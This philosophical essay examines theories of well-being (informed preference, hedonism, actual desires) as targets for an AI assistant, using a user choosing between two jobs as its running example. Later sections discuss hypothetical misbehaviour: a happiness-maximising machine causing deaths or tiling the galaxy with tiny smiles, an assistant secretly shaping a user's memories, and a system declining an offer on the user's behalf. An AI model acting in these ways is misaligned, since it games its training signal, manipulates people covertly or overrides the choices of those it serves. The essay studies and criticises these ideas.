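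Shemmer thinks that the incoherence argument he finds in both Sobel and Rosati succeeds against Railton's view as usually stated, but he sets it aside to ask how the advisor should decide what to recommend. The advisor cannot simply recommend what he would enjoy himself. If he has a trained palate, he may want fine wine for himself but know that the actual person would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. He therefore needs some standard for adjusting his own wishes to the other person's circumstances. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory set out to explain.

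In Shemmer's other example, an advisor undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. He then wants the actual person to convert too, although that person has no reason to. Shemmer concludes that advice should be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. This rules out the convert's advice, but it also limits advisors to wishes whose reasons they could reliably convey. Shemmer thinks the resulting account no longer matches the ordinary idea of well-being, since something could be good for a person even if nobody could justify it to them.

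This restriction is a serious problem for a theory of well-being, but it looks sensible for an assistant. An assistant that can't explain to Mira, or to anyone she would trust, why she should prefer B has little justification for pushing her towards it.

These problems would shrink if the advisor only had to report how each life felt. The villager's contentment and the scientist's excitement are features of their lives, so any advisor who experienced both accurately should give roughly the same report, whatever the advisor's character. Nobody would need to decide which of Mira's selves to inform. But this advisor would be measuring happiness. Informed preferences were supposed to allow for someone who sees that B feels better and still wants A, and that requires a judge with concerns of their own. The objections are therefore most serious where informed preference and lived experience differ.

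### Same facts, different desires

Even a person of fixed character can respond differently to the same fact depending on how it is presented. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman made this point against Brandt's test of whether a desire survives repeated, vivid reminders of the facts. Facts affect people only when presented in some form, and the form influences what they want.

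Suppose job A requires ninety minutes of commuting a day. Someone can give Mira that figure, tell her that it adds up to about three weeks of her waking life over a year of 230 working days, or show her a film of the train in February. All three are accurate, but she might accept the job after hearing the figure and refuse it after seeing the film. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help much, because a vivid film of the office might lead her to accept it.

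Velleman also notes that no actual person could know everything. To make Mira fully informed, one would have to alter her mind considerably, and there are many ways to do that. A Mira with a much larger memory might want different things from a Mira who thinks a thousand times faster. So there may be several answers to what she would want if she knew everything, and a theorist who picks one way of altering her mind needs a reason for choosing it.

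In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb adds that someone who goes over the same facts again and again may become bored, bitter or indifferent, so Brandt's procedure could remove a desire through repetition alone. Loeb also observes that learning enough would take lifetimes, and that people's judgments may keep shifting as they learn more. Limiting the information to the science of the person's own day would make their good depend implausibly on when they lived.

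The more modest target, a preference that holds however the options are presented, avoids most of this trouble. But Velleman's point still applies to an assistant that tries to stay neutral, because it has to present the commute in some way.

### Choices that change the chooser

Psychologists can correct an ordinary misforecast by asking people who have had the experience. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that forecasts about some major choices can't be corrected this way. An experience can be transformative because nobody can know what it is like before having it, or because it changes what the person cares about most. Paul argues that having a first child is often transformative in both ways.

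Paul's best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand it. They are sincere, but they judge the new life with vampire tastes. A human who finds the idea of drinking blood repellent has to decide whether those tastes should count. Paul does not think statistics about how other people responded solve the problem, because a person who relied only on them would have to set aside their own view of what the future would be like for them. She suggests that people facing such a choice ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like, including the preferences it would give them.

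This problem goes further than miswanting. A prospective parent who overestimates the pleasures of parenthood by two points makes the same sort of mistake as Mira, and a good survey could correct it. But the survey would not show whether to judge the result by the person's current standards or by those they would have as a parent.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, illustrates this problem with choices that change what the chooser prefers. In one, a philosopher can take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they choose. In another, a person will want to be single if they marry and married if they stay single. If what is better for people depends on what they prefer, we need to know which preference to use, but in these cases the choice itself determines which preference they will have.

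Bykvist shows that two natural principles can then contradict each other. The numbers in the table below represent a woman's attitude to each life as a whole. A positive number means she favours the life, zero means she is indifferent to it, and a negative number means she is against it.

| | Her attitude to life 1 | Her attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

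Suppose someone would prefer life 1 to life 2 whichever she led, but would be indifferent to life 1 while leading it and would favour life 2 while leading that. If a life is good for someone when they favour it as they live it, then life 2 is good for her and life 1 is not. Life 1 then can't be better for her, even though her preference seems to imply that it is.

Bykvist accepts that making her better informed would sometimes remove the conflict, but it would not always do so. A bachelor who wants to marry only on condition that he would go on wanting to be married may lose interest when he learns that he would dislike it. But people's ideals are usually not conditional in this way. Someone who wants to be honest in the future wants this even for a future in which they no longer care about honesty. Two possible selves with different ideals could therefore know all the same facts and still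 disagree.

Using whatever preferences the person actually ends up with doesn't help either. Under that rule, the philosopher's life is best if the person goes to Oxford, and the fiddler's life is best if they go to Sweden. Someone trying to decide would already have to know which they were going to choose.

Bykvist's own solution is to ask each possible self only about the life she leads. In the table, this means comparing the 0 at the top left with the 6 at the bottom right, so life 2 is better. This assumes that we can say how much more one possible self favours her life than another favours hers. Bykvist thinks this is no stranger than saying that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

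Bykvist's solution keeps people's attitudes as the standard but gives up the single informed judge. This is closer to a standard based on lived experience, but still differs from it. A monk might strongly favour a hard life because of his ideals, and Bykvist's method would count that life as good for him even if he felt cheerful less often than his brother in the city. The method has to exclude some attitudes, or it would approve of any life that made people devoted to it. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes have already passed whatever test a theorist sets for being rational, autonomous and authentic, and much of the difficulty lies in that test.

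### Parliaments and models

An AI system might not need to put all this knowledge into one humanlike mind. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who examined whether Sobel's objections also defeat Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, suggest a parliament, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in their life and developing in different ways. Some of these versions would then get seats in the parliament, where they would vote on the person's choices and trade votes with one another.

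Muehlhauser and Williamson think that a parliament whose members each live one of the person's possible lives escapes three of the four objections. The members reach a single decision by voting and trading, even though their views differ. Nobody needs amnesia between lives, so nobody has to recover the memories of other lives and risk going mad. They concede that the members, accustomed to better lives, might still vote that the actual person would be better off dead.

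They also see new difficulties. No member has the experience to compare every life, so members may misjudge what they have missed. If many of the possible lives would drive the person insane, a random selection could produce an insane majority. And simulations accurate enough to vote as people would might themselves be people, and the system would then have obligations to them.

Bykvist's examples raise a further problem, which is that the result can depend on how many seats each life gets. The Oxford philosopher votes for Oxford and the fiddler votes for Sweden. In the marriage case, every married member votes for the single life and every single member votes for marriage. Trading helps when members care about different things to different degrees, but someone still has to allocate the seats before the trading starts. Muehlhauser and Williamson think they would learn something useful about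 what they value from the outcome, but they do not offer the parliament as a definition of a person's good. The outcome may well be informative when most members agree.

Yudkowsky challenges Sobel more fundamentally by questioning whether a good judge has to have lived the lives being judged. An advisor who experienced heroin addiction from the inside would, while addicted, think heroin was a wonderful idea. Yudkowsky wants a system that extrapolates his wishes to predict this craving without treating it as a reason to give him heroin. The system would model how he would judge possible future experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he has yet to acquire. It could consider many lives this way without living them, so it would have no experiences to forget and later recall.

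He also has an answer to the death wish. People feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, and they measure both from their current position. An advisor who thinks like this will see Mira's life as an enormous loss. But evaluations that shift with the starting point are inconsistent, so any procedure that extracts coherent values from a person has to convert them into evaluations of outcomes. A system that did this, and also had an accurate model of the actual Mira, would see that an ordinary improvement in her life would bring her real joy, rather than measuring her life against its own position.

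Yudkowsky says that his approach moves part of the problem into how the model is built, since the model must care about a person's future selves without simply adopting their cravings. He also admits that he does not know how something without conscious experiences could value such experiences accurately.

The heroin case shows that living a life doesn't always qualify someone to judge it. But relying on current values also has a drawback. A man who has never cared for music could dismiss a music lover's enthusiasm as a craving produced by concerts, and he would be right that the concerts caused it. To treat heroin and music differently, one has to say which changes of mind count as learning something and which only create a new appetite. A complete list of facts about brains and concerts doesn't obviously contain the answer. One possible test is whether people are glad to have the new desire.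 This would help with heroin, since addicts can hate their craving and still have it, while the music lover is glad to love music. But it wouldn't settle whether a contented convert had learned something, because the convert is also glad of the conversion.

### What people ask an assistant

Most requests for advice don't raise this difficulty. Choosing a restaurant, a laptop or a route to the airport leaves a person's tastes much the same, so the assistant can compare a few options without considering every other life the person might lead. Such a choice isn't hard just because the option is new. Someone who has never eaten pineapple can't know what it tastes like, but can buy a slice and find out.

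Mira's choice between the two jobs is also mostly an easy case, because people in similar jobs can report how their days go, and a year in either job need not change her ideals. If she has overrated A, she will learn that from their reports. None of Sobel's or Rosati's objections gives an assistant a reason to withhold those reports.

The hard cases are options that would change the standards by which the person judges them. Having a first child, joining a strict religious order or leaving a country permanently can do this. Suppose a survey found that converts to some faith rate their lives at 7.5 and comparable people outside it rate theirs at 7. If the attitudes of both groups pass the test for being rational and autonomous, Bykvist's method favours converting. A man who believes the faith is false may reasonably be unmoved, and correcting his forecast of how he would feel as a convert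 won't change that. Whether his informed preference is to convert depends on whether the person being informed is the man he is now or the believer he would become.

Some everyday requests contain a hard case that the user does not mention. If job B would keep Mira from starting a family, her question about two jobs is partly about whether to become a parent. An assistant can tell her what raising a child usually costs, how it affects sleep and income, and what parents and people without children say about their lives. Some of this may correct a false picture of either life. But if she then asks whether her present wish for a career or the attachments she would form as a mother should carry more weight, the assistant has no survey that answers her question.

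## The case for aiming at lived experience

An assistant that aimed only at good feelings could compare how Mira would feel in a life with a career and in a life as a mother, then recommend the one that feels better. It would not have to decide whether her present wish for a career outweighs the attachments she would form as a mother. Miswanting provides a simple argument for this hedonic view. If a system knew how each job would feel to Mira, it could aim at the feeling directly. Working out what she would want if she knew this too seems unnecessary, because the system could already act on what it knows.

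The view also gives clear answers where preferences give none. A newborn has no opinion about which life to lead but can be comfortable or in pain. An observer couldn't learn from the amnesiac's choices or memories that one of his two toasters shocks him, but could learn it from his gasp. A defender of informed preferences can correctly reply that the amnesiac would avoid that toaster if he knew about the shocks. But he would avoid it because the shocks hurt, so it seems backwards to say that they are bad for him because he would avoid them.

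### Adding up moments

To aim at feelings, a system needs a way to tell which of two stretches of life feels better overall. Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, with zero as the neutral point. The total utility of an episode, in the simplest version of their theory, is

total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and the integral runs from the start of the episode to the end. On a graph of feeling against time, the integral is the area between the curve and the zero line, with area below the line counted as negative. If the feeling stays constant within each hour, the integral is the sum of the hourly values.

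Suppose that 5 is the neutral point on Mira's scale from 0 to 10, so that her lived averages of 6 and 7 become +1 and +2. Her working days might look like this:

| | How the eight hours feel | Total utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | Six hours at 0, then two hours at +4 | 8 | +1 |
| Job B | Eight hours at +2 | 16 | +2 |

Here B has both the higher total and the higher average. The two measures can rank episodes differently when the episodes differ in length, since sixteen hours at +1 have the same total as eight hours at +2 but half the average.

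Kahneman and colleagues prove that total utility must take roughly this form if it meets three conditions:

1. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its total.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing part of an episode with something better raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

The third condition applies to feelings rather than activities. A strenuous walk is a worse way to spend the afternoon for someone who played tennis all morning, but the theory adds up feelings, and the walker's tiredness already affects how the walk feels. A day that starts badly and improves therefore has the same total as a day with the same feelings in reverse order. Someone who still thinks a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse cares about something besides how the moments feel.

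The three conditions alone yield ∫ v(u(t)) dt, which need not equal the plain sum. Here v converts reported feelings into units one can add. It must be zero at the neutral point and never decrease as feelings improve, but it can otherwise take many shapes. Suppose v leaves +2 at 2 but turns +4 into 10, so that an hour of intense pleasure counts as much as five hours of mild pleasure. Mira's day in job A then scores 20, and her day in job B still scores 16.

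The plain sum makes sense only if the sizes of differences between feelings can be compared, and the step from 0 to +2 is as large as the step from +2 to +4. People's reports that one moment felt better than another don't establish this. Someone has to judge how many hours of mild pleasure an hour of intense pleasure is worth, and if Mira makes that judgment, the calculation depends on her preferences again.

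### What people remember of pain

People usually rate an experience afterwards, and their rating can differ from how it felt at the time. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at a painful 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. Most of them found this less painful, though it still hurt. Half the students had the long trial first. All of them expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat.

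Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus more, and nobody who wanted to minimize pain would have chosen it. The choice depended on how the pain ended. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. On average, the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer but said it had caused less discomfort overall. The researchers call the choice a mistake. Nobody mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that students would have turned down a dry towel if offered one after 60 seconds.

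*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For a random half, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which hurt less than the examination itself. These patients rated the final minutes at 1.7 on a ten-point pain scale, compared with 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards they rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. Over the next five years or so, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the colonoscopy and its findings.

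Psychologists explain such results by the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moments, and give its length little or no weight (duration neglect). Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues combined 174 results in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022) and found that the peak and end together predict people's later judgments well, with a correlation of 0.58, while duration had essentially no effect.

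However, the average feeling over the whole episode predicted later judgments about as well as the peak and end did. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain had a correlation of 0.56 with later judgments, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment alone and 0.33 for the final minutes alone. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, an experiment with a demanding mental task, the average, peak and end each helped to predict remembered discomfort, but the total over time did not. People therefore seem to remember how intense an experience was fairly well, but remember poorly how much of it there was.

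Under the peak-end rule, Mira would remember a day in job A as a 4, since it peaks and ends at +4, and a day in job B as only a 2. She would then prefer A in hindsight, although B has twice the total. But the evidence for the rule comes mostly from short episodes. Kahneman and colleagues call their own findings illustrative because they studied only such episodes, and people were passive in them. According to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, research on three national samples found that people's evaluations of a whole day followed its average feeling, with each part weighted by its length, and depended little on how the day ended. If so, Mira would probably remember her days in B as the better ones.

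### Hindsight as a correction

One remedy for miswanting is to ask people later, when they know how things turned out. Mill's competent judges rely on hindsight, and so does Yudkowsky when he says that Fred will later wish he had chosen the other box. A developer could likewise ask users to rate an assistant's advice a month after taking it instead of immediately. Mira's later rating would no longer depend on her forecast of 8, but it would depend on what she remembered. Memory also shapes the next forecast. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people can learn from experience only to maximize the utility they remember, so someone can keep making the same poor choice without realizing it.

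These errors are a smaller problem for informed preferences than for hindsight. When Varey and Kahneman described a longer and a shorter unpleasant episode side by side, people almost always chose the one with less pain. A student who saw graphs of the pain in both cold-water trials would presumably do the same, since a fully informed person would take duration into account. Defenders of informed preferences, like hedonists, can therefore say that choosing the long trial is a mistake. Both need records made during the experience, because neither can rely on what people say about it later.

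Memory lasts longer than the feeling at the time, so one might ask why the feeling should count for more. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, raised this as a moral problem for doctors who could prolong a procedure so that patients judge it less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argued that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. Under the theory of total utility, memories count too, because remembering is itself an experience. The total for a safari includes the later evenings of slides and stories, and the total for a colonoscopy includes any dread of the next one. If a few minutes of mild discomfort spare a patient years of dread, the longer procedure has the higher total.

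A higher total would not make it right to prolong the procedure in secret. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that most patients would consider extra minutes of pain important enough to be told about, but that telling them might spoil the effect. An assistant that secretly arranged a user's week to leave pleasant memories would be open to the same objection.

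### Pleasure, liking and satisfaction

According to hedonism, a person's well-being consists entirely in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Plant points out in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that this gives people no say in what is good for them. A struggling artist might be happier as an accountant but firmly believe that painting makes for a better life. A hedonist has to say that accountancy would be better for the artist, just as job B would be better for Mira even if she saw the figures and still wanted A. Many people find this hard to accept, and some also doubt that simulated pleasures could be as good for someone as real ones.

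Pallies (2025), in *Hedonic Subjectivism*, keeps pleasure at the centre of well-being without making it the only good. Pallies imagines three violinists playing at a party, all too absorbed to notice whether anyone is listening. Newbie would be thrilled to have an audience but doesn't expect one. Diva takes attention for granted and hates to be ignored. Paycheck only wants the fee. Pallies thinks it is very good for Newbie if the guests listen and very bad for Diva if they don't, while Paycheck is hardly affected either way. Newbie and Diva both prefer to have an audience, so preference alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Pallies's explanation is that Newbie is disposed to feel pleasure at being heard, while Diva is disposed to feel displeasure at being ignored.

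On this view, having an audience is good for Newbie apart from any pleasure it gives her, so she benefits even if she never learns that people were listening. A hedonist would say that an audience she never finds out about adds nothing to her well-being. The difference matters for an alignment target because a system that recorded only Newbie's feelings would give no weight to whether the audience was real.

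Pallies's view can also explain why Mira might do better in A. If she takes pleasure in doing worthwhile work, then the work is good for her in its own right, and this could make up for the missing point of happiness. If she merely approves of such work and takes no pleasure in it, her approval does not make it good for her. (Pallies leaves open whether some things benefit people whatever their attitudes.)

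It is less clear that the view avoids miswanting. Pallies counts pleasantly imagining something as a way of taking pleasure in it, as when a person daydreams about owning a flying car. Mira's pleasure in imagining job A would then seem to count in the job's favour, even if the job turned out to be dull. A defender of the view could count her displeasure in the job against it, but would need to say how much weight that has relative to her pleasure in imagining it.

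Social scientists more often measure life satisfaction. They ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and some hold that well-being consists in this judgment. The theory is appealing because it lets people apply their own standards, so the artist can report a good life despite being miserable. Plant argues that it is a preference theory, because people can judge their lives as a whole only by comparing them with how they want them to go. If Plant is right, a system trained to raise life satisfaction would be aiming at what people want for their lives rather than how their lives feel.

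Plant also objects to life satisfaction as a theory of well-being. If people's judgments settle how well their lives go, anyone can have a perfect life by deciding that they have one. Sumner, a leading defender of the theory, requires the judgment to be informed and free of manipulation, but Plant replies that a well-informed person could still judge their life perfect for any reason they liked, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Most people probably can't change their sincere opinion of their lives at will, so this is less of a practical worry. But the theory still implies that a person who managed it would have the best life possible, which is awkward for its defenders.

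The other objection is that a dog can suffer but presumably can't judge its life as a whole, so the life satisfaction theory implies that setting it on fire doesn't reduce its well-being. One could reply that happiness is what matters for dogs and satisfaction is what matters for people, but Plant objects that at some point in human evolution, a child's well-being would then have consisted in something quite different from its parents' because of a slight difference in mental ability. This objection seems decisive against life satisfaction as a complete theory of well-being, though not against using it as evidence about the well-being of people who can report it.

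### Can anyone measure how a life feels?

Kahneman and colleagues point out that loudness is as private as pleasure, yet psychologists have measured how it rises with the physical strength of a sound and found a similar relation from person to person. They report equally orderly results for the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. Observers can often judge another person's feelings too. In an earlier colonoscopy study, an observer estimated patients' discomfort every minute, and the peak and end of these estimates predicted how the patients later rated the procedure (a correlation of 0.71).

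The mild and mixed feelings of an ordinary working day are harder to report than an electric shock. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), argues that people often misjudge even their current experience. He describes sincerely denying that he is angry about doing the dishes when his wife can see the anger in his face. Daniel Haybron, in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007), describes people who stop noticing a refrigerator's whine and realize how unpleasant it was only when it stops. Mira might similarly fail to notice a constant low level of stress in job A, and she would then report feeling better than she does.

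People may also use the scale differently. Suppose people in job A have unusually cheerful colleagues and reserve a 7 for exceptional days, while people in job B give a 7 for ordinary contentment. The 6 and the 7 in Mira's table could then describe the same feeling. The theory of total utility assumes that a given number always means the same thing. Kahneman and colleagues accept that this is unlikely when the situations are radically different, such as infancy and adulthood. Becoming a parent may also change what counts as a good day. Aiming at experience avoids the question of which of Mira's selves should judge her life, but it still requires both selves to use the scale in the same way.

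To avoid errors of memory, researchers use experience sampling, in which a beeper prompts people during the day to record how they feel. In the Day Reconstruction Method, which is less intrusive, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how each one felt. Plant notes that this takes about 40 minutes, whereas answering a question about life satisfaction takes less than 30 seconds. People report the length of each episode separately from how it felt, so researchers can weight the feelings by duration, which people tend to neglect. Neither method captures feelings that people fail to notice or corrects for differences in how they use the scale.

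A perfect record of Mira's feelings would still leave out what she thinks of them. Anna Alexandrova made this kind of criticism of Kahneman's measure in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's "Objective Happiness"* (2005), arguing that people's later judgments about their experience are not always errors to be removed. Someone who enjoyed a rival's humiliation may be ashamed of it the next day, and someone who trained for a marathon may value the painful hours. These people may remember accurately how they felt and evaluate the feeling differently, whereas a record made at the time could correct only a false memory. The cold-water students, by contrast, were mistaken about a fact, since they thought the long trial had caused less discomfort.

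Some of these problems matter less if a system only has to rank options. It doesn't need precise figures to tell that chronic pain feels worse than good health. But Mira's jobs differ by only one point, and a small difference in how people use the scale or a little unnoticed stress could erase that gap.

### Hibbard's happiness detectors

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed human happiness as a goal for machines. He argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that machines should instead have values that guide what they learn. Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as a source of reward and penalty. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, so they could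 act on their own forecast where a person's was wrong.

Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, since that would raise the average. He suggested modelling the machine's values on the love of a mother, who values each child and attends to whichever one needs her. He also wanted the machines to predict other measures of people's quality of life, such as health and wealth, so his proposal was never purely hedonic.

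Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, objected that examples of happy and unhappy faces don't determine what a machine will learn. He tells a possibly apocryphal story about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed their tests but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognize clouds, and all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days. Similarly, a machine trained on photographs of smiles might count a microscopic model of a smiling face as a smile. If the training examples include no such models, a rule that counts them as smiles and a rule that excludes them both fit the examples perfectly, and a powerful machine that learned the first rule might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

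Hibbard replied that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would recognize human expressions better than people do and would not mistake tiny pictures for them. He added that he had already moved beyond the 2001 idea. In a 2004 version, as Yudkowsky describes it, people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness, and happiness would reinforce the machine's other behaviour. Yudkowsky answered that the same difficulty remains, because the machine would have to learn from examples what counts as agreement. In his view, people find it obvious that a microscopic model isn't a smile because they know what they want the machine to do, and the photographs don't contain that knowledge.

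Hibbard was right about recognition, since present-day AI models can easily explain why a picture of a smile is not a happy person. But a model can understand a distinction that its training signal doesn't reward, and other distinctions are harder to draw. A user who smiles at the end of a conversation may have enjoyed all of it, or may have been bored until the last minute and remember it fondly anyway. The smile may also express satisfaction with life as a whole, or pleasure at news that is false. A developer who wants a system to pursue only one of these kinds of happiness needs examples where one kind is present and another is absent, and has to decide how to label them. If the developer asks the people concerned which kind they care about, their answers will be statements of preference.

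## The case for stated wishes and agreed standards

A developer who doubts that an ideal advisor is possible could ask people what they care about and take their answers as they stand, rather than turn to pleasure as the target. Several philosophers think people's actual wants are enough to explain why miswanting is bad for them, without appealing to what a better-informed version of themselves would want.

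### Ill-informed wants as mistaken means

In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) finds the reasons for counting only informed desires inadequate. Since full-information accounts also face serious criticisms, Murphy thinks theorists should drop the appeal to ideal information.

That seems to leave a theory of actual desires with no way to explain how getting what one wants can be bad. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, replies that such a theory can explain this quite easily. It counts only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Someone who turns on a CD player in order to hear the Pixies is better off only if they hear the Pixies. Each satisfied basic desire adds its intensity to the person's well-being, and each frustrated one subtracts it:

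well-being = total intensity of satisfied basic desires − total intensity of frustrated basic desires

In one of Heathwood's examples, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that pollution will make him sick. Suppose his wish to quench his thirst has an intensity of 3. The wishes that sickness would frustrate, such as his wishes to eat and sleep comfortably, have a combined intensity of 10.

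| | Thirst, in the next hour | Health, in the following week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He drinks | +3 | −10 | −7 |
| He does not drink | −3 | +10 | +7 |

If we consider only the first hour, the man is better off drinking from the river. Heathwood therefore holds that satisfying this desire is good in itself but bad all things considered, because of its consequences. The man's other desires explain why he shouldn't drink, so nobody has to ask what an informed version of him would say.

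The same reasoning applies when information does not correct a preference. A person may know that a tooth needs drilling and still not want to see the dentist. Brandt might say that they have not pictured the facts vividly enough. Heathwood only has to count the toothache and the meals the person will be unable to enjoy.

If Mira wants job A only because she expects to be happier there, the job is like the CD player. Her basic desire is to be happy, and job B would satisfy it better. We can show that she is making a mistake if we know what she wants and how the two jobs feel, so we don't need an ideal advisor. If she also wants worthwhile work for its own sake, that desire counts too, and A may be the better choice. In both cases, Heathwood's theory gives the same answer as an informed-preference theory, because a wrong forecast of liking is a wrong belief about means.

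Some wants disappear as soon as people satisfy them. Sidgwick compared the objects of these wants to Dead Sea apples, which turn to "dust and ashes in the eating", and thought that full information would solve the problem because people would know in advance that they would be disappointed. Heathwood instead counts getting something as good for a person only if they still want it while they have it. On this view, someone who orders a vacuum-powered haircutting device after watching an infomercial, but no longer wants it when it arrives, gains nothing from owning it. If they are delighted with it, Heathwood counts it as good for them, however manipulative the advertising was, unless paying for it frustrated more important wants.

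There are still things people would love but do not want, such as pineapple for someone who has never tried it. Eden Lin's *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019) argues that a theory can cover these cases by looking at the attitude a person has in the possible world where they get the thing. On this view, pineapple is good for someone who likes it when they eat it, even if they did not want it beforehand. This resembles Bykvist's proposal to ask each possible self only about the life she leads. Lin's approach still relies on an attitude the person does not have yet, but it is the attitude of an ordinary person eating pineapple, not of someone who knows everything.

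### Wants that are not means

The approach is harder to apply to a want that is not a means to anything. Suppose Mira wants to take over the newspaper her grandmother edited, for its own sake and not because she expects to enjoy it. She believes the paper stood up to a dictatorship. In fact, her grandmother printed whatever the censors sent her. Correcting Mira's affective forecast would not help, because her want is not based on one.

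A defender of actual desires can answer that Mira's basic desire is to carry on a brave newspaper, so taking over this one would not satisfy it. That may well be right, but checking it requires asking whether she would still want the paper if she knew its history, which is a question about her informed preference. Similarly, the natural way to find out whether she wants job A only for happiness is to ask whether she would still want it at a lived average of 6. So a theory of actual desires can explain what makes something good for Mira without the ideal self, but a system that applied the theory to her would need much the same evidence as one that aimed at her informed preference.

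The theories give different answers if the false belief only caused the want. Perhaps Mira came to love the paper because of stories she heard as a child, and now wants it for its own sake, though she would stop wanting it if she learned the truth. If she never learns it, Heathwood's theory counts her years as editor as good for her, but a full-information account does not. Neither answer is obviously wrong. People disagree in the same way about a marriage that stays happy because one partner never discovers the other's affair.

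Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people with few opportunities often stop wanting what they cannot have. A theory that defines well-being by actual desires then seems to count these people as well off. The usual remedy is to ignore such adaptive preferences, or to replace them with the ones people would form in better conditions. In *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (2016), Stéphane Lemaire rejects this remedy and argues that a theory based on people's actual attitudes can explain why adaptation leaves them worse off.

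Heathwood's sum suggests one way this could happen. A woman who has given up on school, travel and money of her own might have two modest wants left, each with an intensity of 3. If she satisfies both, her total is 6. Her sister, who moved abroad, has ten wants of the same intensity and satisfies eight, so her total is 24 − 6 = 18, and she has the better life despite more disappointments. But the explanation fails if the first woman's two remaining wants are much stronger. At an intensity of 12 each, they would give her a total of 24, and the theory would rank her life above her sister's.

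An assistant that only waits for instructions would do little for the first woman in either case. If she has stopped thinking of school as possible, she will not ask about scholarships, so someone else has to mention them first.

### Acting on consent that nobody gave

Telling people about options they have overlooked is very different from choosing for them. Suppose a system has correctly predicted that Mira would prefer B if she were informed. That does not entitle it to decline job A on her behalf, because she has not agreed, even if she would agree given the same information. Taking a man's bicycle from his shed and leaving £100 is theft, even if he would gladly have sold it for that price. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same point when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was objecting to Rawls's attempt to derive principles of justice from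 what people would agree to under ideal conditions.

Doctors go by what an unconscious patient would have wanted because they cannot ask the patient. An assistant can ask Mira, and can first tell her what people in jobs like A report. Once she has considered this, her actual preference takes the information into account. If she switches to B, there is nothing to overrule. If she still wants A, the assistant could justify overruling her in favor of her informed preference only by claiming that she has not really taken the information in. That is sometimes true, but it is easy to claim about anyone who disagrees.

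Respect for Mira's authority also affects what counts as helping her. Suppose she has seen the 6 and the 7 and still wants A, but a friend who believes that only happiness matters secretly persuades the employer to withdraw the offer. If some things are good for people regardless of anyone's attitudes, the friend can at least claim to be right about what is good for her, and their dispute is the familiar one about paternalism. If there are no such facts, he seems only to be imposing his own wishes about how her life should go, whereas a friend who served her informed preference would be serving one of her own aims.

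That argument favours informed preferences over happiness, but nobody can apply it in every case. Some people, even when fully informed, want a rival to fail or a stranger to suffer. Few people would want a helper to serve those wishes, but a helper who refuses is already choosing among other people's aims by his own standard.

People sometimes thank those who overruled them. A man whose friends took his car keys at a party may be grateful the next morning. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1972) described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will later see the restrictions were wise. If consent can come afterwards, a system might be entitled to act on a confident prediction that Mira will thank it.

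However, later thanks are weak evidence that an intervention was right. Gilbert and Wilson found that people come to terms with most outcomes more readily than they expect, so Mira might be grateful for whichever job she ended up in. In Bykvist's example, the Oxford philosopher and the Swedish folk fiddler would each thank whoever had pushed them into their life. The drinker's gratitude is stronger evidence because he had wanted to get home alive all along and was too drunk to judge the risk.

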